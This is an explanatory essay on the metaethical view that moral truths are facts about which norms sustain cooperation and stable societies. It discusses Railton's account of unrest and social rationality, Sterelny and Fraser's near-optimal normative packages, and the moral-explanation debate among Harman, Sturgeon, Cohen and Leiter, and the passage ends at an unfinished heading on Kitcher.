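# Moral Truths as Facts About Stable Societies

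## What does it mean to say that moral truths are facts about stable societies?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral statements mean and what, if anything, makes them true. According to one family of views, moral statements are true or false because of facts about which norms and institutions let people go on living and cooperating together and which undermine cooperation. These views have no agreed name or single founder, so they are called "the stability view" here. Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, defend a weaker version, on which moral truths are truths about what supports cooperation, but everyday moral thinking also serves other purposes and only partly fits those truths. Stronger versions equate moral truth with whatever helps a group survive. Peter Railton's theory, which ties rightness to what people would rationally approve if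 everyone's interests counted equally, also belongs to this family.

### "Breaking promises is wrong"

The sentence "breaking promises is wrong" looks grammatically like a report of fact. Geoff Sayre-McCord, in the July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), compares the claim that a man is obligated to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Moral realists take this likeness at face value, holding that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true.

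Non-cognitivists think moral sentences have the grammar of factual statements but don't state facts. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, cites A. J. Ayer, for whom "stealing money is wrong" amounts to "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On this view, nothing could make "breaking promises is wrong" true, because it states nothing. But people also reason with such sentences. Someone can say "if breaking promises is wrong, then talking your brother into breaking his is wrong" without disapproving of anything. Joyce thinks this kind of linguistic evidence may be an insurmountable problem for Ayer's version of non-cognitivism.

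An error theorist thinks that moral sentences make real assertions, but that those assertions are not true. Joyce compares this to an atheist's attitude to "God loves you", which the atheist thinks is untrue because there is no God. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, argued that moral facts would have to be states of the world with motivation somehow built into them, and he saw no reason to believe that such things exist.

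For a relativist, the sentence can be true, but only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. A non-naturalist calls it true without that qualification. Michael Ridge, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Non-Naturalism*, defines non-naturalism as the view that moral properties exist and are neither identical with nor reducible to natural properties. G. E. Moore is the standard example of a non-naturalist. A non-naturalist could even agree that every norm that wrecks cooperation is bad, and deny only that being bad is the same thing as wrecking cooperation.

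People who hold the stability view assert that kind of identity. When people can rely on one another's word, they can lend tools, work now in exchange for help at harvest, and plan around what others have said they will do. A norm against breaking promises belongs to a set of norms that keeps such arrangements going, and on this view, that fact makes it true that breaking promises is wrong.

Promises are a favorable case for the view, since many philosophers already explain the duty to keep them in social terms. Liberman (2020) traces one such account to David Hume, who thought we have reason to keep promises because breaking them damages our reputation for being trustworthy, and another to John Rawls, who thought that a promise-breaker free-rides on a valuable practice. Both accounts explain only a single duty. Rawls's also assumes that free-riding is wrong, whereas a defender of the stability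 view has to say what that wrongness consists in.

Scanlon (1998) notes in *Promising* that some philosophers instead see a broken promise as a direct wrong to the person whose expectations it disappoints. Suppose a man makes a promise to a dying friend, with no witness, and quietly fails to keep it. This does no damage to the practice of promising. A defender of the stability view can reply that the relevant facts concern norms rather than single acts, and that the man acted wrongly because he broke a norm that societies do well to have. This reply reaches the right verdict, but it is less clear that it gives the right reason, since most people would say that he wronged his friend.

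### How the debate stands

Ethical naturalism is the position that moral facts are natural facts, meaning roughly the kind we can learn about through scientific methods. Philosophers agree on little more exact than this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) discusses. The vagueness does little harm to the stability view, because whether a norm keeps cooperation going is a question for economists, historians and anthropologists on almost any account of science.

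According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62% of philosophers who answered a 2020 survey accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% toward anti-realism. A finer question, with 1,024 respondents, allowed more than one answer:

| Position | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism (a form of non-cognitivism) | 11% |
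| Error theory | 5% |

Constructivists, the third group, hold that moral truths spell out commitments people already have, as seen from an idealised standpoint such as that of fully rational agents. The survey included no question about the stability view, which is one of several naturalist proposals, so the 32% measures only sympathy for naturalism in general.

Moore argued in 1903 that, whatever natural property a thing has, one can still sensibly ask whether the thing is good. For a long time philosophers thought this refuted every version of naturalism. Sayre-McCord writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that few now believe one can know in advance that no good argument for identifying moral facts with natural facts will be found. This leaves room for naturalism but doesn't support any particular version of it. Sayre-McCord also leaves open whether moral facts must be independent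 of human nature and human practices or can be tied to them in some way, and the stability view depends on the answer.

### Facts about people that opinion does not settle

Norms are a group's rules about what its members may, must or must not do in various situations. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) include the rule against breaking promises and rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Norms don't have to be written down. People maintain them by expecting others to follow them and by frowning on, gossiping about or punishing those who don't.

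An institution is a lasting system of norms, roles and sanctions, such as a government, a family or a legal system. The sociologist Jonathan Turner's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, includes the phrase "relatively stable patterns of human activity". Some stability is therefore part of what the word means, so lasting is not enough to make an institution morally better, because all institutions last. The stability view has to be about what institutions do for the people living under them.

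Norms and institutions consist largely of human attitudes, so how could facts about them be *stance-independent*, meaning not made true by anyone's opinion or attitude?

Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1,000. Everyone could be wrong about what the diamond is made of, but if everyone thought it was worth more, it would be worth more. The question for the stability view is whether a fact about promising is more like the diamond's composition or its value.

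A fact can depend on human nature without depending on human opinion, as scurvy shows. A diet without vitamin C makes people ill entirely because of how human bodies work, and creatures with a different metabolism would be fine on it. But generations of sailors held false theories of the disease and kept dying of it, because their beliefs did not change its cause.

Social facts are harder because opinions have effects in society. Sterelny and Fraser therefore distinguish causing a fact from constituting it. Whether an insult harms someone may depend partly on how that person sees it, so attitudes help to cause the harm, but nobody's verdict settles whether harm occurred. The same is true of norms. If the members of a group stopped expecting one another to keep promises, this would affect lending and trade whether or not the group considered the change an improvement. Because the whole group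 could be mistaken about the change, the fact about promising is more like the carbon example than the price example.

Other philosophers set a stricter test. Terence Cuneo counts a fact as stance-independent only if we can fully explain what it is without mentioning any attitude, actual or hypothetical. The stability view probably fails this test, because a full account of a norm mentions people's expectations, and Railton's version also mentions what people *would* approve. Whether this matters depends on what the test is for. Sayre-McCord points out that requiring complete independence from minds would rule out realism about psychology, which seems far too strict. Most people want an objective ethics to allow that a society can be wrong about right and wrong, and Sterelny and Fraser's looser standard allows this.

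### Four claims

The stability view is a bundle, and it helps to take it apart, because critics of the view reject different pieces.

1. Moral statements are true or false, and some are true.
2. What makes them true is the effect of norms and institutions on whether people can keep living and cooperating together.
3. People can discover these effects.
4. The norms must work across a range of conditions, not only here and now.

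Non-cognitivists and error theorists reject the first claim. Moore accepted it and rejected the second.

Sterelny and Fraser are the most explicit on the second. They hold that moral truths specify rules belonging to "near-optimal normative packages", sets of norms that would help produce large and suitably shared gains from cooperation if a group adopted them. A rule about promises may do a great deal of good alongside courts and a habit of honest record-keeping, but very little without them, so a norm's standing depends on the package it belongs to.

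The third claim distinguishes the view from one on which moral facts exist but cannot be discovered. Sterelny and Fraser treat it as part of realism. They point to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who identified general features that make collective action problems easier to solve, and to evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how patterns of behaviour spread and settle in a population. Its models often have several equilibria (patterns that nobody gains by abandoning while everyone else keeps to them), and some produce much larger gains from cooperation than others. Still, the third claim is a separate one and needs its own defence. Joyce observes that the more independent a fact is of opinion, the more room there is for everyone to be mistaken about it. The effects of a marriage law or an inheritance rule may take a century to appear, and they are hard to separate from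 the effects of wars and harvests.

A hypothetical village shows what the fourth claim adds. Everybody there knows everybody else, and promises bind only between neighbours. Gossip is enough to deal with cheats, and the village is peaceful for generations. Then a new road brings strangers, credit and distant buyers, and the villagers find that nobody outside will deal with them. Without the fourth claim, their narrow rule would count as morally correct until the road arrived. The fourth claim makes the village's peaceful history poor evidence for the rule, because that history comes from only one set of conditions. Versions of the view differ on how wide the range of conditions should be. Sterelny and Fraser say that the best package for a group depends on its size, heterogeneity and way of life, which suggests a fairly narrow range.

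### Two ideas that are easy to confuse with it

Many scientists think that humans evolved a psychology for learning and enforcing norms because norms made large-scale cooperation possible. Some add that competition between groups spread the norms that served cooperation best. This descriptive thesis is about why people have moral beliefs, and an error theorist can accept all of it. Sterelny and Fraser draw a parallel with religion. If belief in watchful gods helped groups hold together, that would explain the belief without requiring any gods to exist. The stability view adds to this thesis the second claim, that facts about cooperation make moral statements true.

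A norm could also be right because of what it does for cooperation now, even if the psychology behind norms first evolved for something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on norm psychology mentions Jonathan Birch's hypothesis that core parts of that psychology first evolved for passing on complex craft skills, such as toolmaking.

The other idea is that whatever a society accepts is right for that society. If "wrong" just means "disapproved of by my community", a dissenter who says "My community approves of this, and my community is wrong" is contradicting herself. On the stability view, she is making an ordinary claim about the effects of a norm, and the evidence may support it.

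The stability view allows right conduct to vary from place to place, which resembles relativism but is distinct from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) illustrates the difference with polygamy. Suppose consequences determine what is right, and polygamy has good consequences in one society and bad ones in another. Then "polygamy is right in circumstances A" and "polygamy is wrong in circumstances B" are both true for everyone. A relativist instead claims that "polygamy is right," with no circumstances specified, is true relative to one society's fundamental values and false relative to another's.

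In practice, the line between the stability view and relativism is not sharp. David Copp holds that an act is wrong only relative to the moral code that a society would be rationally required to choose. That choice depends mostly on needs that all societies share, such as maintaining their population and their system of cooperation. This is very close to the stability view, but Copp calls it a form of relativism because a society's other values also have some effect on the choice. David Wong likewise thinks that human nature and the need for cooperation rule out many moralities but leave more than one true. To avoid being a relativist, a holder of the stability view has to say that right norms differ between societies only because circumstances differ, and never because values do. This is hard to maintain because what people already value is one of their circumstances. It affects which norms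 they will stick to, and a norm can help hold a society together only if people stick to it.

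## How could unrest show that a society's norms are wrong?

People who do badly under a norm often stop following it, and Peter Railton built a theory of right and wrong around the consequences. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) argues that a society creates a potential for unrest when it gives too little weight to some group's interests, and that this unrest can improve the society's norms.

The theory is unusual among stability views because it doesn't equate right norms with stable ones. Railton writes that it "emphasizes conflict rather than equilibrium". On his account, an unjust society can last for centuries. It is unjust because of how it treats people's interests, and unrest is at most a symptom of that. So it matters how reliable the symptom is and whether the injustice causes it.

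Railton thinks we are entitled to believe in a realm of facts if those facts hold whatever we think about them and if we interact with them in ways that shape what we think and do. Facts about the physical world meet both conditions, since plans based on false beliefs about it tend to fail. Railton tries to show that facts about value meet them too, starting with what is good for a single person.

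### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his reasoning about means and ends. If Lonnie-Plus were about to take Lonnie's place, he would presumably want himself to want clear fluids. Lonnie therefore has an *objective interest* in clear fluids, and for Railton a thing is good for a person exactly when it would satisfy one of that person's objective interests.

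Railton says that facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the drinks on sale make clear fluids good for him. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus, his imaginary adviser, would recommend them, so the fluids aren't good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Railton compares this to a perfectly informed physicist estimating how fast a lump of uranium will decay. The estimate is right because of facts about the uranium, and making it doesn't affect the rate of decay.

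The story also shows how wants can gradually move toward interests. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He then sees a 7-Up sign, buys a bottle because the brand is familiar, drinks several more, and feels much better the next morning. After a few more trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad, though he may not know why.

Railton argues on evolutionary grounds that people generally have some such mechanism, since creatures whose wants never adjusted to their needs would not have lasted long. He grants that this has only a "breezy plausibility", and that the mechanism often fails. It becomes less reliable as the link between a choice and its bad results grows less direct. People can go through a normal life without noticing some of their most basic interests, and a culture can instil wants that conflict with those interests.

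### The roof that fell in

Railton uses the example of a collapsed roof to get from "good for Lonnie" to "ought". We can explain the collapse by saying that, with that much snow, the rafters ought to have been 2 × 8s, and the builder had used 2 × 6s. We could also say, without using "ought", that a roof of that design needs rafters of at least 2 × 8 to bear that load. The "ought" conveys information because snow does bring down roofs that don't meet this standard. Railton calls such explanations *criterial*. They cite a standard, together with some process that weeds out whatever fails to meet it.

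Individual behaviour follows the same pattern. Inefficient habits frustrate the people who have them, so over the years many of us acquire more efficient ones without deciding to. Railton's example is the adult who has somehow learned to go to the dentist without being pushed.

Railton's standard for morality is *social rationality*, meaning what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and everyone's interests counted equally. Because the information is full, the interests that count are objective ones, such as Lonnie's need for water rather than his craving for milk. "Everyone" means all who might be affected, including people in other societies. Norms are right to the degree that they approximate this standard.

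Like utilitarianism, the theory adds up interests and favours the greatest total, but it doesn't assume that happiness or any other single good underlies them all. It needs a way to compare different people's interests. Railton assumes that fully informed people would mostly agree on whether it matters more that Ann gets one thing or that Bob gets another, and he admits that this is a "rather strong" assumption. He also allows that some people may need repulsive things to flourish. Their interests would presumably go into the total with everyone else's.

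### From neglect to unrest

Railton thinks discontent leads societies to correct bad norms. A person who ignores some of his own interests tends to become dissatisfied, and Railton expects similar discontent when a form of production or a social hierarchy heavily discounts a group's interests. The group and its allies then have a motive to press for fuller recognition, and if they succeed, norms move toward what social rationality requires. His examples are the rebellions against feudal estates and the later movements for religious freedom, the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining. He doesn't think the process needs democracy, and he cites William Taylor's history of colonial Mexican villages as evidence that even very hierarchical societies have made concessions.

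If a society neglects the interests of the people at the bottom, Railton expects alienation, poor morale and weakening authority even if everyone, including those people, thinks the society is just. He expects these effects to appear before anyone's opinion changes, and to help explain why opinions change later. The theory depends heavily on this claim, because if only *beliefs* about injustice had effects, injustice itself would explain nothing.

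The absence of unrest is poor evidence that a society's norms are good, because the potential for unrest often goes unrealised. Socialisation can keep people's wants so far from their interests that they feel no frustration. A group may also be too scattered or weak to organise, or it may face overwhelming repression. Unrest breaks out when members of the group have new experiences, gain resources, see repression weaken, or discover that change is possible.

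Unrest is imperfect evidence too. Railton notes that long-suffering groups often rise up only when someone threatens their customary entitlements, and that their stated aims are frequently conservative. Privileged groups also rebel. Slaveholders led eleven American states out of the Union in 1860 and 1861 and into a war, but this doesn't show that the United States had been giving their interests less than equal weight. An arrangement can also count everybody's interests equally and still leave a minority badly off, because the majority gains more than the minority loses. That minority may well be restless under norms that are right by Railton's standard.

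Unrest shows that some people's interests or wants are being frustrated. To find out whether the norms are wrong, we have to judge the complaint by considering everyone else's interests too, and we can't do that from the unrest alone.

Some groups will never rebel. Railton mentions children and future generations, and says pressure on their behalf has to come from people who have made these groups' interests part of their own. He admits he has little to say about how this happens.

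He is equally careful about progress. New World plantation slavery emerged late in history and lasted for hundreds of years, so he thinks it would be silly to expect a steady trend toward social rationality. He claims only that, in some circumstances, there is an uneven long-run trend toward including groups "capable of some degree of mobilization". *Moral Teleology*, a recent book on moral progress, defends the bolder claim that existing mechanisms consistently drive societies toward moral improvement.

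### What Railton expects history to look like

Railton offers, with some trepidation, three historical patterns in support of the theory. One is that the scope of moral concern has widened. Many tribal peoples used a single word for their tribe and for humanity, whereas moral theorists today reject any boundary narrower than the species. Another is that people now tend to justify norms by their effects on human interests, whereas they once appealed to divine commands, codes of honour or the order of the cosmos. It is easy to think of other explanations for such broad trends, such as the growth of trade and of states, or the decline of religion.

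His remaining pattern is a better test because it distinguishes norms that should improve early from those that should lag. Norms should approach social rationality soonest where almost everyone has similar interests, almost everyone could harm others, and the benefits of restraint are obvious even in a small group, as with prohibitions on violence, theft and promise-breaking. Progress should be slow where some people have far more power to harm than others, or where the gains from cooperation are hard to see. His examples are slavery, caste, the subordination of women, authoritarian government and the question of what we owe to unrelated strangers. The pattern also seems to hold between societies, where norms against aggression are stronger than norms in favour of redistribution.

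The historical record looks roughly like this. But Railton calls his own efforts "armchair social science", and he concedes that evidence this coarse can't distinguish his standard from similar ones, such as a standard based on both the total benefits and how they are distributed.

None of this guarantees that a tyrant has any reason of his own to behave better. Railton accepts that, and compares morality to logic. Someone may hold two contradictory beliefs about a half-forgotten acquaintance and have no good reason to spend time finding and correcting them, but the beliefs still contradict each other. In the same way, an act can be wrong even if the person doing it has no reason to stop. Railton suggests changing social arrangements so that doing right more often serves people's actual ends.

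### The burning cat

Railton's argument requires moral facts to explain something, and Gilbert Harman had argued in 1977 that they don't. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), a set of course notes, retells his main example. You see some hoodlums burning a cat and think "that's wrong!" You think so because you already believe that cruelty to animals is wrong, and whether it really *is* wrong makes no difference to the explanation. But when a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, the best explanation is that a proton went through. On Harman's view, moral facts don't help explain observations the way protons do.

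Nicholas Sturgeon answered with a test, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's (2009) lecture notes. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would still have been true had the assumption been false. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would never have ordered the Holocaust, and nobody today would think him depraved. By this test, his depravity is relevant to explaining both what he did and what we believe about him. Sturgeon likewise argues that the American anti-slavery movement would have grown more slowly if slavery had been, and remained, a milder institution.

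The test assumes for the sake of argument that moral facts exist, so it can't prove that they do. This is less damaging than it sounds, since a physicist who says the trail would not have appeared without a proton also assumes that protons exist. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Sturgeon adds that false theories lead people to false observations in both ethics and science.

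A more serious problem is that the test is too easy to pass. To imagine Hitler without his depravity, we have to take away some of his hatreds and ambitions, and those alone would explain the orders. *Just No Damned Good* makes the general point that an act or institution has a moral property in virtue of other facts about it, and that those facts explain what happened equally well.

Railton replied to this kind of argument with an example from chemistry. Chemists explain how elements combine by their valence, roughly the number of bonds an atom can form. Physicists can explain valence by the structure of the atom, but nobody concludes from this that valence explains nothing. The reply seems right but incomplete. We accept valence as an explanation because it brings order to a vast number of chemical facts, and a moral realist has to show that "unjust" does something comparable for history.

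### Did slavery's injustice help to end it?

Harman's example is about explaining a belief, but moral facts might also explain events. *Moral Explanations* gives "The injustice of slavery contributed to its demise" as one example. Joshua Cohen made the best-known case for that claim in *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997), which he first drafted for a 1986 symposium on moral realism.

Michael Blake summarises the argument in his review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays* (2012), the book in which Cohen later collected it. Slavery was unjust because it was opposed to the material well-being, autonomy and dignity of slaves. Those same facts made slavery hard to preserve, because they led slaves to resist in ways that cost their owners a great deal and led other people to oppose it on moral grounds. The injustice of slavery is therefore part of the reason it ended. Cohen says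 explicitly that he means the injustice itself, not only that some people thought slavery wrong.

Blake thinks injustice is more resilient than Cohen allows, because people are good at persuading themselves that an unjust institution is just. He considers economic inequality in the United States unjust, but most Americans polled by Gallup in 2011 did not find it morally troubling, and many poorer voters opposed policies that would have reduced it. Knowing that an institution is unjust may barely help us predict whether it will survive. Blake also questions what it means for an institution to end, because much of what made slavery repugnant returned under Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation that arose after federal troops left the South.

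Neither doubt refutes Cohen outright. Smoking can explain a man's death even though many smokers live to old age, and injustice could likewise help explain why one institution fell even though other unjust institutions survive. But the doubts weaken the idea that we could infer moral truths from history, because if injustice makes collapse only slightly more likely, a collapse is only weak evidence of injustice.

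There is also little agreement on what causes moral progress. *The dynamics of moral progress* argues that abolition came about mainly because the social, economic and epistemic conditions in which people made moral judgements changed, not because particular individuals had new insights. Rehren and Blunden, in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. These arguments cast doubt on one of Cohen's two routes, which explains abolition by people recognising a moral truth, but not on the other, which runs through the slaves' own resistance. A defender of Cohen could therefore rely on resistance and claim only that natural moral facts cause *some* of the changes we regard as progress. That claim is compatible with what sociologists know about mass movements, but so is the claim that moral facts cause none of these changes.

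### Interests and power

Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, accepts that the usual argument for realism depends on explanation, but thinks that Sturgeon's test is too weak. Leiter requires moral facts to belong to the best explanation, not just to be relevant to one. He judges explanations by how many kinds of fact they cover and how few special assumptions they need. By these criteria, he finds Hitler's depravity "a bit of a joke" as an explanation, because it repeats what we wanted explained. He prefers the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson's account of Hitler, which makes no use of moral facts.

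Slaves had strong interests that slavery frustrated, and they resisted when they could. Leiter points out that one can define "interest" without moral content, for instance as what someone would want under suitable conditions, without endorsing what they would want. If the slaves' interests and their power to act on them explain the resistance, adding that slavery was unjust doesn't seem to explain any more of it.

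His example of segregation is more concrete. He says standard histories emphasise the migration of black Southerners to Northern districts, where they gained real political power; the frustration of black veterans who could not use the GI Bill; and the Cold War competition for support in Africa and Asia. The wrongness of segregation isn't on this list. But Railton could use much of the list to support his own theory, in which the key factor is a group whose interests a society has discounted and which then acquires the means to press them. The veterans with a grievance and the voters with new power fit that description, though the Cold War is a factor from outside the theory.

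So the disagreement is partly about a definition. If injustice *is* the discounting of interests that Railton describes, then an explanation in terms of those interests is a moral explanation, much as an explanation that mentions H₂O is about water. Leiter recognises that this makes Railton a special case. He replies that such a definition must improve our explanations to be justified, and that it also needs an independent defence, since Kantians and many others would reject it. He expects the definition to fail because recognisably moral opinions are so diverse.

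Cohen's essay makes it clearer why a moral standard needs an independent defence. Cohen draws on the theories of Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, in which justice is roughly what people could agree to on fair terms, while Railton adds up people's interests. Both can explain the fall of slavery in much the same way, so that explanation gives us no reason to prefer one standard to the other.

Another weakness of Railton's standard is its requirement that everyone's interests count equally. Snow presses on every roof according to the same physical laws, whoever lives under it, but social pressure depends on who is exerting it. A king might have to choose between taxing fifty palace guards and taxing a thousand scattered shepherds. Taxing the shepherds does far more harm if everybody counts equally, but taxing the guards is far more likely to get him overthrown, so he taxes the shepherds. This process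 favours norms that satisfy people in proportion to the trouble they can cause. It will favour social rationality only where the ability to cause trouble is spread fairly evenly. That may be why norms against theft and violence come early, since almost anyone can steal or hit.

Railton could answer that discounting the shepherds' interests creates the potential for unrest, and that power determines only whether unrest occurs. But the poverty the tax causes seems enough to explain the shepherds' discontent. We need the idea of equal weight only when we ask whether they are right to complain.

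## Could moral truths be facts about what keeps cooperation going?

Railton builds fairness into his standard by counting everyone's interests equally. Sterelny and Fraser try to derive it from what keeps cooperation going. People who get too little out of a joint effort slack off, quit or fight, so an arrangement that lasts has to be fair enough to keep nearly everyone in it.

### What makes a maxim true

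Sterelny and Fraser count a moral maxim as true if it belongs to a near-optimal package of norms, one that would bring a group large and appropriately distributed gains from cooperation.

Suppose six people fish with one net, and by custom its owner keeps two-thirds of the catch. They could instead divide the catch into seven equal shares, two for the owner and one for each of the others. In a good week they would catch the same number of fish under either custom, but under the present one the other five have little reason to go out in bad weather or mend the net. The alternative is therefore the better candidate for a near-optimal package, even if all six think the present custom is right.

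Sterelny and Fraser write "appropriately distributed, and hence stable", which suggests that a distribution is appropriate when it gives almost everyone an incentive to keep cooperating. On this reading, fairness matters only as far as it keeps the arrangement stable. If "appropriately" instead meant "justly", the definition would explain moral truth in terms of a moral truth.

The norms in a good package are rules of thumb. Someone who always repays her debts will sometimes lose out, but over many choices she does reasonably well, partly because people keep lending to her.

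Naturalists often compare moral facts with the fact that water is H₂O, since people knew a lot about water long before they knew what it was. Sterelny and Fraser accept that lesson but find the comparison misleading, because a norm against theft doesn't consist of smaller facts about cooperation in the way that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. They prefer a comparison with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of the mind. According to Dennett, the organisation of a person's brain limits which beliefs and desires we can attribute to her, but several descriptions may fit equally well, and a single belief need not correspond to any particular part of the brain. Facts about cooperation would limit the choice of norms in the same loose way, so there may be no unique set of moral truths.

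### How people come to accept better norms

Sterelny and Fraser offer an evolutionary explanation of why moral beliefs might reflect facts about what keeps cooperation going. They argue that moral thinking evolved partly because people needed others to choose them as partners, and the surest way to get a good reputation is often to deserve it. Social life also became too complicated for people to settle every question of property, work and family as it arose. Customs became norms as people came to rely on them and to resent anyone who departed from them.

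This explains why people have norms, but not why they would have good ones. For that, Sterelny and Fraser describe three ways of learning.

One way we could learn such moral truths is through the social emotions. A child who gives away half a biscuit sees the other child's pleasure, feels some of it too, and notices that sharing feels good. Biological and cultural selection have long favored feelings that support cooperation, so what repels us is likely to be something an efficient norm would forbid. This seems most plausible for harms we can see. Our feelings are a much poorer guide to inheritance law, where the people who lose out may not have been born yet.

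People also learn by watching how others live. In a society with many subcultures, neighbours who follow different norms serve as natural experiments, because others can see whether they help one another, whether freeloaders exploit them, and whether feuds ruin their lives. Sterelny and Fraser point out that parents teach morality by its effects when they ask a child what would happen if everyone did that. But that question is hard to answer by watching neighbours, because a freeloader may live very well as long as most people around him aren't freeloaders.

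The remaining route is cultural group selection, in which groups with better norms prosper and their norms spread. It mattered most in the past, when communities were smaller and more uniform and their members had few alternatives to compare. Norms that kept the peace and restrained selfishness would have helped a community to prosper. But a community's success depends on all its norms together, as well as its soil, neighbours and luck, so it is weak evidence about any single norm.

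Sterelny and Fraser claim only that these routes produce "some tendency for better norms to be found". They admit that the process is noisy and other influences often override it. Still, their view requires true moral beliefs to have a different kind of history from false ones, because we would be right only by luck if facts about cooperation had not helped shape the true ones.

### Stars, swamps and witches

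People near the Mediterranean around AD 200 had most of their astronomy wrong. They counted the sun and moon as planets but not the earth, and many believed in astrology. But they could pick out the same stars night after night, steer by them and keep a calendar. These skills worked because they depended on how the sky really behaves. If day length had varied with the seasons in some other way, people would have noticed and adjusted.

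Seventeenth-century beliefs about witches had no such connection with the world. Burning witches didn't save the crops, so the practice failed even by the witch-hunters' own standards. Perhaps persecution drew the survivors together, though Sterelny and Fraser doubt it. Even then, the details of the belief wouldn't have mattered, because the survivors could have bonded just as well over killing people for having tainted blood or for being "alien zombies".

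Other cases fall in between. Some Amazonian peoples forbid pregnant women to eat fish that feed on other fish. The taboo protects them because toxins build up in animals near the top of the food chain, but it is rigid. If they could recognise the toxin in any food and always avoided it, their belief would be closer to ancient astronomy. European physicians had reached roughly that stage with malaria by the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They connected it with wetlands and treated it with quinine, but blamed it on swamp vapours.

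Sterelny and Fraser think morality is most like ancient astronomy. People mix morality up with origin myths and strange ideas about purity, but some moral beliefs help them succeed in many different projects because those beliefs fit the facts about cooperation. Success here means getting what serves one's interests, not leaving more descendants, so their view differs from theories that equate morality with survival.

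Sterelny and Fraser call this a partial vindication of morality, because people have always used moral thinking for other purposes too. It helps them show which group they belong to and coordinate with one another, and a belief can serve those purposes without being true. Even when moral thinking does respond to facts about cooperation, it is often wrong. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that it may have worked better in the small, fairly equal foraging bands of the Pleistocene, before farming, than in the first states, where elites could use it for their own ends.

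The comparison with astronomy can't establish that morality is about cooperation. A navigator who reaches port has evidence that his way of steering by the stars works, whatever he thinks a star is. But better cooperation is evidence of correct moral beliefs only if morality is about cooperation.

### The norm against cruelty

Sterelny and Fraser think that "do not be cruel" and "do not inflict severe pain for fun" belong to most sets of norms that support stable cooperation. Governments no longer stage executions as entertainment, partly because people came to accept a norm against cruelty. On this account, people accepted the norm because it is true. To support this claim, Sterelny and Fraser imagine humans with a different psychology, who could cooperate only if most of them supported cruel punishments. They conjecture that such people would feel differently about cruelty. If so, our attitude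 to cruelty depends on what makes cooperation possible for creatures like us, and our belief that cruelty is wrong tracks that fact.

The thought experiment shows what tracking would involve, but it isn't evidence that it occurred. States that hanged people before cheering crowds also collected taxes, raised armies and fed large cities. Showing that the norm spread because it is true would require evidence that people cooperate better without such spectacles, and that this helped cause the change.

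In a footnote, Sterelny and Fraser respond to a reader's suggestion that some optimal packages might permit or even encourage cruelty. They replace "cruel", which they say is already a moral word, with "taking pleasure in the pain of others". They then concede that it is "not so hard to imagine" an optimal package including a norm in favour of such pleasure, if the norm got people to punish freeloaders and bullies. They add that it might be appropriate to enjoy the suffering of people who deserve to suffer.

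But "deserve" is a moral word too. On Sterelny and Fraser's theory, "they deserve punishment" presumably has to mean something like "the best package would have us punish them", and the definition doesn't guarantee that only bullies and cheats would be punished. Many people would say that gloating over a thief's pain is ugly even if it deters theft, but the theory implies that it would be right in some possible societies.

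Real societies come fairly close to the case in the footnote. *Naturalizing Moral Naturalism* (Isserow 2023) discusses the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's study of 50 hunter-gatherer groups, 24 of which reported killing members who violated norms of reciprocity. The victims had often terrorised the group, such as by repeated murder, and groups used shaming and ostracism far more often than killing. Isserow doubts that the harsher punishment norms were near-optimal, since each killing removed a member of the group's support network and milder penalties might have worked better. That could well be true, but a defender can say "it probably isn't near-optimal" about almost any ugly norm. The reply is convincing only when someone has compared the alternatives, and Isserow accepts that this comparison has to be made case by case.

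### When a false moral belief pays

People can gain from sharing their neighbours' moral mistakes, whereas people in the ancient world had little to gain from sharing mistakes about the planets unless religion was involved. Suppose a community forbids men and women to mix socially. A man who talks to women as he would to anyone else becomes unpredictable, and others grow wary of him. He has to believe in the rule as well as follow it, because his neighbours also judge his moral opinions. Sterelny and Fraser conclude that once a norm is in place, people have an incentive to accept it even if it damages cooperation.

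Isserow gives the example of foot-binding in China. It began as a display of wealth, since only rich families could afford to disable someone who might otherwise have worked. Once every family did it, it no longer showed wealth, and everyone was worse off than if no one had. But no family could stop alone, because a daughter with unbound feet would have trouble finding a husband. The practice was an equilibrium, but on Sterelny and Fraser's theory the belief that supported it was false. So their view is very different from the idea that any norm that survives is right.

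Sterelny and Fraser think that true moral beliefs also bring rewards. We want partners who deal fairly and keep their word, perhaps especially where such people are rare. And most of life takes place in families, clubs and workplaces, where a few decent people who stand up to freeloaders can make things better for themselves and everyone else.

These rewards are real for virtues like honesty, which one person can practise to her own advantage. They do much less against a bad norm like foot-binding, because the choice of partners kept it going.

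### Kitcher's alternative: progress before truth

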